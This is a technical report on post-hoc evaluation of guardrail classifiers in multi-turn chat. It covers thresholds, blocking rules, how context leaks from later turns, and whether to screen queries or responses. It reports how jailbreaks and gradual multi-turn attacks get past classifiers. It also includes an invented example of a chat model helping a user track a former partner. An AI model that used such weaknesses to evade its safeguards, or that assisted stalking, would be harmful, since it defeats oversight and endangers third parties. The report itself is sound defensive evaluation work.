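# Guardrail classifiers applied after the fact to multi-turn dialogues: how thresholds and blocking rules shape safety evaluations

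## What guardrail classifiers are and how filtering after generation works

A guardrail classifier is a model, separate from the chat model, that scores text for safety and can cause a product to withhold it. The text may be the user's query, the chat model's response, or both. Companies add these classifiers to chat models already trained to refuse dangerous requests, and evaluators want to know how much safety the classifiers add. Many evaluators use a shortcut called post-hoc filtering, in which they generate and store complete dialogues between a user and a chat model with no classifier in place, then run the classifier over the stored text to compute what it would have stopped. Live filtering runs the classifier during the dialogue, so the user and the model continue from what the product showed.

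A turn is one user query and the model's response to it, so a five-turn dialogue has ten texts that a classifier can score.

### Why a model that refuses still gets a classifier

Trained refusals sometimes fail, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests for cyberattack help in jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards, system-level classifiers and detection after the fact, would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

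How much a classifier adds depends on how often the model fails without it. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo on plain harmful prompts, and it refused 93% of them unaided. Checks on both input and output raised the figure to about 99% but also blocked 2% of helpful requests. The gain is much larger against jailbreaks. The first classifiers described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) saw a similar fall, from 74% to 3%, when they put a guard model around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. A second kind of attack still succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A block rate measured on one chat model and one kind of attack therefore does not generalize well to others.

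A classifier is easier to change than the model behind it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with very strict filters, and asking "What is protein?" was once enough to move a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it in August, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

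Anthropic's first version of this layer increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Anthropic now screens all traffic with a probe that needs little compute and reads the chat model's internal activations. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger ensemble. The newer system adds about 1% to compute use, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic. OpenAI has a similar system for biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers flag content for a slower reasoning model to review. An evaluator who tests one open classifier at one threshold is therefore testing a simpler system than the largest companies run.

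### The two releases of 2023

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, sits as a proxy between the user and the chat model. A user's message goes through an input check before it reaches the model, and the model's response goes through an output check before the user sees it. Most live systems still work this way. NeMo's checks were prompts that asked a general-purpose language model whether the message or response was acceptable.

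Llama Guard, which Meta released that December, was trained for the job. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explain why existing online moderation tools, such as the Perspective API, did not suffice. None of them distinguished the risk posed by a user from the risk posed by an AI's answer. They also enforced fixed policies, relied on small models, and could not be retrained by customers. The team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them. Llama Guard's instructions specify whether to assess the user's messages or the AI's. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chat model tells him to steal one from a zoo. The query is classed as safe, but the response is classed as unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

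### What the classifier returns

Llama Guard's output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". If the word is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories the text violates. The model assigns a probability to each possible first word, and Inan and colleagues derive the classifier's score from that probability.

A classifier flags a query or response as unsafe when the score it assigns is at or above the threshold. A block is the action taken on that flag, when the product withholds the text or the evaluator counts it as withheld. A flag doesn't always lead to a block. In Fable 5, for example, a flag sends the request to a less capable model, which may well answer it.

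Classifiers in use in 2026 include Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Artificial Analysis compared all three in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Because their output formats differ, it first had to convert every answer into a safe-or-unsafe label. Gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy at run time and reasons about the text before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) instead proposes a classifier that condenses the request and the response into one internal representation $h$ and computes a probability of harm in a single pass, $p = \sigma(g(h))$, where $g$ is a small trained layer and $\sigma$ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1.

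In post-hoc work, an evaluator can try any threshold if they have stored the classifier's probabilities, but with only the verdicts they are limited to the cut-off built into the classifier.

In this report, post-hoc filtering starts only after the whole dialogue is over. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-hoc" differently, for a safeguard that waits for a complete response instead of monitoring it word by word. Such a safeguard can still work live, between turns.

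### The procedure, step by step

In *HRGuard*, for example, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) wrote 1,000 five-turn sequences of user messages about personal relationships, half from users trying to manipulate someone and half from possible victims. Each chat model answered the messages in order, with no classifier present.

The users in these dialogues follow a script. Other evaluators have people or a second language model play the user. A script makes runs comparable, but a scripted user cannot react to what the model writes. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that 55 of 750 scripted user turns looked odd after the model's previous reply, but the first author reviewed them and found none jarring enough to affect the conversation.

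Next the classifier scores every stored query and response. Write $q_t$ for the score of the query in turn $t$, $r_t$ for the score of the response, and $\tau$ for the threshold. If the evaluator screens both sides with the same threshold, turn $t$ has a flag when

$$\max(q_t, r_t) \ge \tau .$$

The first flagged turn is the smallest $t$ for which this holds. A block-propagation rule then determines which turns count as blocked: only the flagged turn, that turn and all later ones, or the whole dialogue. Finally, the outcome judge, a person or model, decides whether what remains is harmful.

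An invented dialogue shows the arithmetic.

| Turn | Query score | Response score | Outcome judge's view of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | harmless |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | harmless |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.04 | harmless: the model refused |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.71 | harmful |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.44 | harmful |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags turn 3 because of the query and turn 4 because of the response. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here one of two harmful turns, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here one of three. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) likewise defines it as the fraction of safe instructions that a guardrail wrongly intercepts. If only flagged turns count as blocked, the harmful response in turn 5 still reaches the user. A threshold of 0.4 would have caught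 it with no further false positives.

In turn 3, the classifier correctly flagged the query as a dangerous request, but the chat model had refused it, so the block only removed a refusal. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on whether the labels describe queries or responses, and an evaluation has to state which.

Attack success rate is instead calculated over attempts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. If each dialogue is one attempt, and an attempt succeeds when at least one harmful response gets through, the dialogue above counts as a success at 0.5 under the turn-only rule, even though the filter stopped half of the harm.

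Tan and colleagues replaced every turn that a classifier labelled unsafe with a fixed refusal and had GPT-4o-mini judge the edited dialogues. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the chat model, 46.9% of the unfiltered dialogues contained harmful help. Filtering with Llama Guard lowered this to 29.6%, with Qwen3Guard to 43.4%, and with Google's ShieldGemma to 45.2%. These general-purpose classifiers were tested on slow emotional manipulation, which seldom looks dangerous in any single message, so the weak results do not carry over to requests such as those for bomb instructions.

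### The same dialogue with a live filter

In live filtering, the classifier scores the user's query before the chat model answers. If the score reaches the threshold, the product shows a refusal and the model never writes a response. Otherwise, the model responds, the classifier scores the response, and the product shows either the response or a refusal. The user reads whatever appears before writing again, and the model's record of the conversation normally contains the refusal in place of the blocked text. A dialogue recorded without the filter can't show how the user would have replied to one of its refusals.

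Besides filtering stored dialogues, Tan and colleagues built their own live gate. It checks all the user's messages so far before each call to the chat model and ends the dialogue the first time it triggers. They had to rerun the benchmark with this gate for every chat model they tested, but not for the three general-purpose classifiers.

### The classifier and the outcome judge

The guardrail classifier selects what to block, and the outcome judge measures how much harm got through. Evaluators often use the same kind of model for both jobs. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a classifier to determine whether an attack had worked, and the most common choice was Llama Guard.

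If the same model both filters and evaluates the responses, using the same input and threshold, it has already blocked every response it would classify as harmful. Measured delivered harm, the harmful responses that reach the user as a share of all attempts, is therefore zero, however many dangerous answers the model missed. Using two versions of one classifier, or two models trained on similar data, also lowers the measured rate, but the size of this effect can't be determined from the table.

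The two jobs also require different judgments. Llama Guard 3 assesses whether a text is unsafe in itself, while the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark assesses whether the output is a clear instance of what the attacker requested. Wan and colleagues describe a chat model that was asked for fake news and produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. A cautious product might reasonably block such a story, but an evaluator who counts it as a successful attack has made a mistake, or at least a choice that needs to be justified.

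Some studies don't independently judge whether responses are harmful. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) mainly measures whether a response is delivered and leaves independent judging of harmfulness as a next step. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), the filter runs first and the judge scores whatever passes. Blocked outputs automatically receive the best score for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness, so the scores correctly show that a filter that blocks everything is safe but useless.

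### Why evaluators generate first and filter later

The main reason is cost. Take 1,000 five-turn dialogues. One classifier reads 10,000 texts, once, and the evaluator stores 10,000 scores. Four classifiers produce 40,000 scores. Ten thresholds and three block-propagation rules are then arithmetic on a stored table, and

$$4 \times 10 \times 3 = 120$$

configurations come out of one set of dialogues. Live testing would need a new set of 1,000 for each configuration, 120,000 dialogues in all, with up to 600,000 calls to the chat model instead of 5,000.

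Filtering after generation reduces judging work less than generation work. If the outcome judge labels each response separately, the same 5,000 labels work for all 120 configurations. If it labels whole filtered dialogues, as in the HRGuard study, each configuration can produce different text to judge, so the total may approach 120,000 judgements even though the chat model generates nothing new.

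Stored dialogues also make classifiers easier to compare. Chat models usually sample their words with some randomness, so two live runs differ even with the same filter. When every classifier is run on the same stored text, any difference in flags comes from the classifiers. Classifiers released later can be run on the same dialogues. *Trust The Typical* (2026) recommends checks after generation for such uses, including retrospective audits and evaluations that make several passes over the same responses.

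Unfiltered dialogues also show what the chat model refuses by itself. In tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues (*0%, 45%, or 99%*, 2026), of every 100 disguised harmful prompts, a text classifier blocked 28 to 30, and the chat models refused another 34 to 44 that it let through. Reporting only total refusals would have made the classifier appear to block more than twice as many prompts as it did.

### The choices, in the order they arise

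1. Which dialogues to generate: the chat model, the number of turns, the mix of harmful and harmless conversations, and whether the user is a person, a script or a simulation.
2. What text the classifier reads when it scores a turn, and under which safety policy. It may see one message alone or the conversation up to that point.
3. Whether to screen queries, responses or both, and at what threshold.
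4. Which turns count as blocked once one turn has a flag.
5. Whether to count errors per turn or per dialogue, since a small false positive rate per turn can grow large over a long conversation.
6. Whether the question requires some live runs as well, because users and models would have behaved differently after a block.
7. Who or what serves as the outcome judge, what it reads, and which total the reported percentages divide by.

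## Deciding what text the classifier reads

A guardrail classifier can score a turn from one message or from the whole dialogue up to that point, and its verdict may depend on which text it reads. Suppose a user describes a former partner who has moved away and cut off contact, and the chat model helps him work out her weekly routine from her public posts. His third message is "Can you put that in a table, with times?" Read alone, the request looks ordinary, and the response, which lists a gym on Monday and a supermarket on Thursday, could be anyone's schedule. Only the earlier turns show that the table would help someone stalk her.

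| Text the classifier reads | Harm it can reveal | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The query alone | An openly dangerous request | A request that depends on earlier turns; a harmful answer to an innocent question |
| The response alone | Text that is dangerous in itself | An answer such as "Yes, the second one works better" |
| The response with its query | A harmful answer to this particular question | A plan that the user builds up over several turns |
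| The latest turn with all earlier turns | A gradual build-up, including the stalking example | Signs that the classifier overlooks in a long text |
| The whole transcript at once | The overall course of a finished dialogue | The turn at which a live filter could have acted |

Context can also show that a message is harmless. "How do I kill it?" sounds alarming on its own, but not when the classifier also reads the previous turn, in which the user says a computer program froze.

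How much of the dialogue the classifier should read depends on the product the evaluator wants to simulate. In 2024, for example, NeMo Guardrails judged each message in isolation by default, so an evaluator who gives it the full history is testing a different configuration, possibly a worse one. Some products pass along only the last few turns. Very long dialogues can exceed the length a classifier accepts. If the software silently drops the earliest turns, a test meant to cover the full history covers only the recent part.

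### How later turns leak into earlier scores

An evaluator working from stored transcripts can easily make the mistake of showing the classifier text that a live filter would not yet have seen. Suppose the evaluator pastes a finished five-turn dialogue into the classifier's prompt and asks which turns are unsafe. In turn 4, the user mentions that his former partner has a restraining order against him. That gives the classifier good reason to flag turn 1 as well, and the evaluator records a block there, even though a live filter would have had to decide on turn 1 before the user wrote turn 4.

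This error makes the filter look more effective than it is. If the evaluation counts every turn after the first flag as blocked, moving that flag from turn 4 to turn 1 adds three blocked turns.

The effect may be large, because multi-turn attacks often start innocently. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model to check the dialogue for signs of manipulation before each answer. In attack dialogues, it found at least one sign at 4% of first turns and at 85% of seventh turns. In harmless dialogues, the rate stayed near zero. So when a live filter reads the opening message, most of the evidence against an attacker doesn't exist yet.

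The remedy is to cut the transcript at every decision. Write $u_t$ for the query in turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the response. A three-turn dialogue then gives six separate inputs:

| Text to score | What the classifier may read |
|---|---|
| Query 1 | $u_1$ |
| Response 1 | $u_1, a_1$ |
| Query 2 | $u_1, a_1, u_2$ |
| Response 2 | $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2$ |
| Query 3 | $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, u_3$ |
| Response 3 | $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, u_3, a_3$ |

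Miah and colleagues prepared their training data in much the same way, expanding each dialogue of $T$ turns into $T$ histories, one ending at each query. The input for a query must leave out the response from the same turn, because a live filter checks the query before the chat model responds.

Pasting in the finished dialogue takes one call to the classifier, while cutting takes one for every query and response. Scoring each message alone takes just as many calls, but cutting makes the classifier read more text in them. With the history included, it reads

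$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[(2t-1)+2t\big] = T(2T+1)$$

messages per dialogue. For five turns that is 55 messages instead of the 10 it would read one at a time, and for twenty turns it is 820 instead of 40. Some software can reuse its computation for the part of the prompt that stays the same, which lowers the cost if the fixed instructions come before the dialogue.

Information can also leak from the stored record around the dialogue. For example, the dataset that accompanies *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) has a column with the harmful goal of each attack next to the conversation. An evaluator who passes the whole record to a classifier shows it the harmful intent it is supposed to detect from the conversation.

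An evaluator can check whether later turns affect the scores of earlier ones by replacing the last turn of some dialogues with an unrelated harmless one and running the classifier again. If the classifier's scores are deterministic, the scores of the earlier turns should not change.

Correct cutting reproduces the live filter's input only up to the first block, after which the live history would contain a refusal.

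### Tests that vary the context

More context does not reliably improve a classifier. Gibbs and colleagues tested this in 2024 with attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. They ran NeMo Guardrails and their own judge prompt, with and without the conversation history, on two OpenAI models. The guardrails read only the user's messages, and an attack counted as blocked if any one of them was flagged.

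NeMo, running on GPT-3.5, missed 45.5% of the attacks when it read each message alone and 62.2% when it read the history. Gibbs and colleagues' own judge missed 5.2% without the history and 17.5% with it. They suggest that NeMo was not built for multi-turn attacks, which seems right but doesn't explain why their judge also got worse. A weak model may be less able to detect a suspicious fragment in a longer text.

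With GPT-4, all four configurations blocked every attack, but NeMo's result means very little because NeMo also flagged 96.1% of completely benign inputs in the same unusual format. The team's judge flagged only 2.1% of those inputs, though it flagged 36% of benign inputs that contained alarming words, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse. Gibbs and colleagues don't report false positives separately with and without history, so we can't tell from their test whether context reduced or increased over-blocking.

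The counting rule also helped the guardrails, because an attack spread over many messages gives a filter many chances to flag something. When Gibbs and colleagues put the same content into a single message, NeMo with GPT-4 missed 51.8% of the attacks, and their judge missed 14.1%.

A larger comparison uses newer classifiers but a much shorter context. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples drawn from real safety policies. For finance, they scored requests alone and then "conversations", which appear to consist of one request and one response from OpenAI's o4-mini, so the test doesn't measure the value of a long history.

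The finance results cover five policy documents, and these figures are for the one from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The "gap" is recall minus the false positive rate, so a classifier that flags at random has a gap of about zero.

| Classifier | Recall, request | False positives, request | Gap | Recall, conversation | False positives, conversation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
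| WildGuard | 85.0% | 0.7% | 84.3 | 83.3% | 1.0% | 82.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 83.6% | 2.4% | 81.2 | 14.6% | 0.0% | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o as a guardrail | 79.8% | 0.0% | 79.8 | 61.7% | 0.0% | 61.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 31.0% | 46.7% | −15.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 58.2% | 0.3% | 57.9 | 78.7% | 49.5% | 29.2 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 47.0% | 9.4% | 37.6 | 48.4% | 4.2% | 44.2 |

IBM's Granite Guardian loses most of its recall on all five documents when the response is added. Llama Guard 4 could barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones without the responses. With them, it loses half of its recall and flags harmless examples more often than harmful ones. NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive improves only in recall, and it now flags half of the harmless examples. Bedrock improves on all five documents, as its recall rises slightly and its false positives fall by more than half.

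Two features of the data limit what these drops prove. First, Kang and colleagues kept only the requests that o4-mini answered, on both sides of the comparison. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out refusals, which are common in real dialogues with well-trained chat models. Second, the labels seem to follow the request, so an example counts as harmful if the user wanted something harmful. If o4-mini gave a cautious and useless answer, a classifier that correctly judged the response harmless would count as having missed a harmful example.

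Part of the pattern may come from Llama Guard's instructions, which specify whose message to assess. Adding a response may change the question from "is this request dangerous?" to "is this answer dangerous?" WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives separate verdicts on the request and the response. Its results may be stable only because the evaluators used its verdict on the request both times.

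A few of the figures look more like the results of software faults than of the classifiers' judgements. The recall of MDJudge 2, another open classifier, falls from 59% to exactly zero on the Turing Institute document. Aegis Defensive has a recall of at least 75% on conversations for four of the documents and 2% for the fifth, with similar false positives throughout. I would not draw conclusions about context from either result.

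In two other areas, Kang and colleagues found the opposite. After they excluded five very weak classifiers, 12 of the remaining 14 had a higher F1 score on conversations about code, and 13 did on conversations about cybersecurity. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct.) They credit the richer context. The code result also has a more specific explanation, because they instructed the model generating insecure-code examples to describe the program without any word that hinted at a vulnerability. The request therefore looks innocent, and only the code reveals the flaw. In finance, the harmful intent is in the request, and a long, polite answer may obscure it. Evaluators can therefore expect the effect of context to depend on where in the conversation the harm appears.

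### Adapting a single-message classifier to dialogues

The easiest way to adapt a classifier to multi-turn dialogues is to rewrite its prompt. Miah and colleagues did this with Llama Guard 3, which they used as a baseline for their own method. They gave it the full conversation so far but asked for a verdict only on the last message. They instructed it to consider how the user's requests were changing and where they were heading, and to treat a message that looks benign on its own as unsafe if the conversation was moving toward harm. They kept the output format the same.

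In a live test, this classifier checked each response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a refusal replaced any response it flagged. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 55.1%, but the reduction varied widely between attacks. For one attack, which escalates in small steps, the success rate fell from 80.8% to 25.8%. For X-Teaming, in which several models plan and revise the attack, it fell only from 90.8% to 89.2%. The share of sensitive but harmless prompts that received full answers fell slightly, from 93.0% to 90.3%.

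Miah and colleagues did not run Llama Guard 3 with its original prompt, so nobody can tell from their results how much the dialogue history contributed. An evaluator with stored dialogues can measure this with little extra work by scoring the same turns with both prompts.

A classifier trained on whole dialogues is not necessarily better. In the same comparison, NBF, a filter that learns which states of a conversation are unsafe from how the conversation unfolds, held the success rate of two attacks to 7.5% but let two others succeed more than 85% of the time.

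Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and compresses the dialogue into text that looks like one message, such as a numbered list of everything the user has written. At turn 10, with messages of 100 tokens each, the full history up to the query has 1,900 tokens and the list has about 1,000. The difference is larger when the chat model writes long answers. In the stalking example, the list would preserve the former partner, the public posts and the table with times, so the classifier could still connect them. This approach would fail if the user had written only "yes" and "go on" while the chat model supplied the dangerous details. The evaluator still has to cut the dialogue before compressing it, and should compress harmless dialogues in the same way, because an unusual format can cause false positives.

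Whatever the method, a classifier that reads histories needs a separate label for each turn. Suppose the first three turns of a five-turn attack are harmless. A classifier that flags only turns 4 and 5 is correct, but if the evaluator copies the label "harmful" from the dialogue to every turn, its recall is two out of five, or 40%. A classifier that has read the ending and flags all five turns gets 100%. With separate labels, both classifiers have full recall, but the first has no false positives and the second has three. Copied labels therefore reward the leak from later turns that cutting the dialogue is meant to prevent.

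Miah and colleagues labelled every cut history separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the labelling, and two trained graduate students independently labelled 200 of the histories as a check. Separate labels take more work, but without them an evaluator can't tell early detection from a false alarm.

### Turning the output into yes or no

Classifiers return their judgements in several formats, and the evaluator needs a rule that turns each of them into a flag.

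| Output | Example | Rule for a flag | What to settle before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generated label | Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" | The label is "unsafe" | How to count unreadable answers |
| Token probabilities | ShieldGemma's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" | The score reaches the threshold | Which tokens to compare |
| Severity levels | Qwen3Guard's "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" | The level is at or above a chosen one | Whether "controversial" counts |
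| A risk number | TRACE's score from 1 to 5 | The number reaches a cut-off | Where the cut-off lies |
| Several verdicts | WildGuard's verdicts on request and response | The relevant verdict is "harmful" | Which verdict applies to which text |

Classifiers sometimes write something other than a label, even though generated labels seem the simplest option. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 harmful responses and writes "unsafe" for 700, "safe" for 200 and something unreadable for 100. Recall is 70% if unreadable answers count as safe, 80% if they count as unsafe, and 78% if the evaluator drops them. The evaluator should treat unreadable answers the way the product would when its classifier fails.

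With token probabilities, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible labels:

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{unsafe}} + p_{\text{safe}}}$$

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.35 and "safe" 0.55, the score is $0.35/(0.35+0.55)$, or about 0.39. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the text, even though the generated label would be "safe". When the model always writes its most likely word and that word is one of the two labels, using the generated label is equivalent to applying a threshold of 0.5 to this score.

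Kang and colleagues found no clear evidence that token probabilities work as calibrated risks, so a score of 0.39 does not mean that 39% of texts with that score are harmful. Some commercial services also return no score. For these reasons, the researchers compared only the final verdicts, which makes all 19 guardrails comparable, but only at their built-in cut-offs.

Severity levels and risk numbers have a middle that the evaluator must assign to one side. TRACE's scale shows what is at stake:

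| Score | Description | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign request | Answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign request | Answer |
| 3 | Harmful direction | Answer with caution |
| 4 | Disguised request for harm | Refuse |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | Refuse |

A cut-off of 4 flags only what TRACE would refuse. Lowering it to 3 also flags conversations that are moving toward harm. This may catch an attack a turn earlier, but it blocks users whom TRACE would have answered carefully.

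Small disagreements about a score matter more near the cut-off, where they can change the action. In the check on Miah and colleagues' labels, Claude's agreement with the two students was 0.84 and 0.86 for the five-point score and 0.81 and 0.82 for the resulting action, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Miah and colleagues attribute the drop to cases where one labeller chose 3 and the other chose 4, on either side of the cut-off. An evaluator who stores the original score as well as the flag can later count how many dialogues are next to the cut-off.

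## Setting the threshold and choosing which side to screen

Once every query and response has a score, the evaluator has to choose a threshold. Write $s_i$ for the score of text $i$, with $y_i = 1$ if the text is harmful and $y_i = 0$ if it is harmless. At a threshold of $\tau$, recall and the false positive rate (FPR) are

$$\text{recall}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = 1 \text{ and } s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = 1]}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = 0 \text{ and } s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = 0]},$$

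where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but can't increase either, so fewer false positives usually cost some recall.

Both rates change only when $\tau$ passes a score that occurs in the data, so the evaluator should count the flags at the chosen threshold rather than estimate the rates from neighbouring points. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) traces an error of this kind in published results for guardrails that compare texts. The public code interpolated between thresholds and gave one classifier a false positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5. Counting its flags gives 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

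### How the threshold decides which turns remain

In a dialogue, the threshold also affects how much of the conversation is left to evaluate. Suppose the evaluator ends each dialogue at its first flag. The user then reaches turn $t$ only if every earlier score is below the threshold:

$$\max_{k<t}\,\max(q_k, r_k) < \tau .$$

The invented five-turn dialogue from the first section has query scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.15, and response scores of 0.01, 0.05, 0.04, 0.71 and 0.44. Its first flagged turn depends on both the threshold and the side the classifier reads:

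| Threshold | Queries only | Responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | turn 2 | turn 4 | turn 2 |
| 0.50 | turn 3 | turn 4 | turn 3 |
| 0.65 | none | turn 4 | turn 4 |
| 0.80 | none | none | none |

The threshold affects which dialogues reach later turns. Suppose 30 of 100 attack dialogues have a harmful response in turn 5. At a high threshold, the filter ends 10 dialogues before turn 5, including 8 of the 30. That leaves 22 harmful responses in 90 dialogues, or 24%. At a low threshold, it ends 60 dialogues before turn 5, including 27 of the 30, which leaves 3 harmful responses in 40 dialogues, or 7.5%. As a share of all 100 dialogues, the figures are 22% and 3%.

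The surviving dialogues are also the ones in which the classifier flagged nothing earlier, so they probably contain the harder cases. Measuring recall only on their last turns would make a strict filter look worse than it is. Evaluators can easily avoid this with stored dialogues, because they also have scores for the turns after a flag. They can compute recall and false positives on all the turns and then apply the blocking rule. Tan and colleagues approximated their threshold sweep for HRGuard this way.

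### Screening queries, responses or both

The most detailed comparison of the two sides uses single turns. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, put the same filter in different places and compared what users would have seen. Annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from harmless to severe. The team sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with external filters switched off and stored the response. People labelled every prompt and response as Safe, Low, Medium or High, and texts labelled Medium or High counted as harmful. The filter, Microsoft's commercial service Azure AI Content Safety, also blocked texts it rated Medium or High.

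Hu and colleagues used two main measures, both calculated as a share of all turns attempted. "Usefulness" is the share in which the user sees a harmless and relevant response. "Harmful Exposure" is the share in which the user sees a harmful response, which is the same as delivered harm.

A repeat of the comparison used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset of messages from real users. This time GPT-5 wrote the responses, a small open classifier filtered them, and language models did the grading.

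| Texts screened | Useful, Microsoft set | Delivered harm, Microsoft set | Useful, ToxicChat | Delivered harm, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Responses only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Queries only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |

Screening only responses blocked the fewest useful answers on both datasets, and screening both prompts and responses let through the least harm. The public classifier had been trained on about half of the ToxicChat prompts, but the ranking of the screening options was the same on the other half.

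The large gap in usefulness on the Microsoft set arose even though the query filter was good at recognising harmful queries. The published rates imply that it flagged 581 of the 618 harmful prompts (94% recall) and 41 of the 632 harmless ones (a 6.5% false positive rate). But the chat models gave a harmful response to only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts, so for most of the harmful prompts it flagged, the filter removed a refusal or another safe answer.

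The size of response screening's lead also depends on the definition of usefulness, which counts a chat model's refusal as useful if it addresses the request but never counts a block by the filter as useful. If a user asks how to plan a shooting, the model's explanation of why it won't help is useful, but a filter's block of the same question is not. An operator who sees no difference between those two outcomes can look only at harmless prompts that ended in a block, of which there were 41 with query screening and 26 with response screening. Response screening is still ahead by this measure, but by 1.2% of all turns instead of 38%.

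The response filter was much less accurate than the query filter. It caught 16 of the 46 harmful responses, a recall of 35%, and also blocked 104 harmless ones. It scored well on usefulness partly because it blocked few responses.

Adding the response filter to the query filter reduced the harmful responses shown from 16 to 12, but it also reduced the useful answers shown by another 25. With the same settings, screening both sides can't let through more harm than screening one, but a difference of four responses is too small to estimate how much it helps. Screening both sides blocked 65 harmless prompts, almost the sum of the 41 and 26 blocked by the two filters separately, so the filters made mistakes on mostly different turns. An evaluator with a fixed limit on false positives therefore has to divide it between the two sides.

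Hu and colleagues propose setting a ceiling on delivered harm and then choosing the most useful option that stays within it:

| Preferred screening | Ceiling on the Microsoft set | Ceiling on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Responses only | 2.40% or more | 0.62% or more |
| Queries only | 1.28% to just under 2.40% | 0.28% to just under 0.62% |
| Both | 0.96% to just under 1.28% | 0.19% to just under 0.28% |
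| None of the three qualifies | under 0.96% | under 0.19% |

The rule requires the operator to state how much harm is acceptable before looking for the best filter. Its application here is weak because it compares only three configurations at one threshold. A response filter with a lower threshold might also meet a ceiling of 1.28%, with less downside than query screening.

The differences were also much smaller in ordinary traffic. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of production, screening only responses instead of both sides would have avoided about 52 blocks and let through about two more harmful responses. An automatic grader supplied the harm labels because privacy rules prevented people from reading the texts.

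How much query screening adds depends on the chat model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put Llama Guard in front of several models and asked 1,100 dangerous medical questions. Unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 38.9% to 0.1% with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Both models' scores for safe and helpful guidance dropped to 1.3 out of 100, from 96.2 in Llama's case, because the fixed refusal gave no medical direction. The filter prevented many unsafe answers from Mistral, but for Llama it mainly replaced helpful refusals with unhelpful ones.

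A product can also rewrite a flagged response instead of blocking it. Hu and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, do this and then ran the filter on the rewrites. On the Microsoft set, 117 of the 120 rewrites passed, and human reviewers found all 117 safe and relevant. Usefulness rose to 95.04%, but the same 30 harmful responses still reached the user because the filter had never flagged them. Many of the rewrites were still refusals, since the system classed 83 of the 120 cases as requests to refuse. In a smaller review, some rewrites about self-harm had also lost the crisis contacts in the original.

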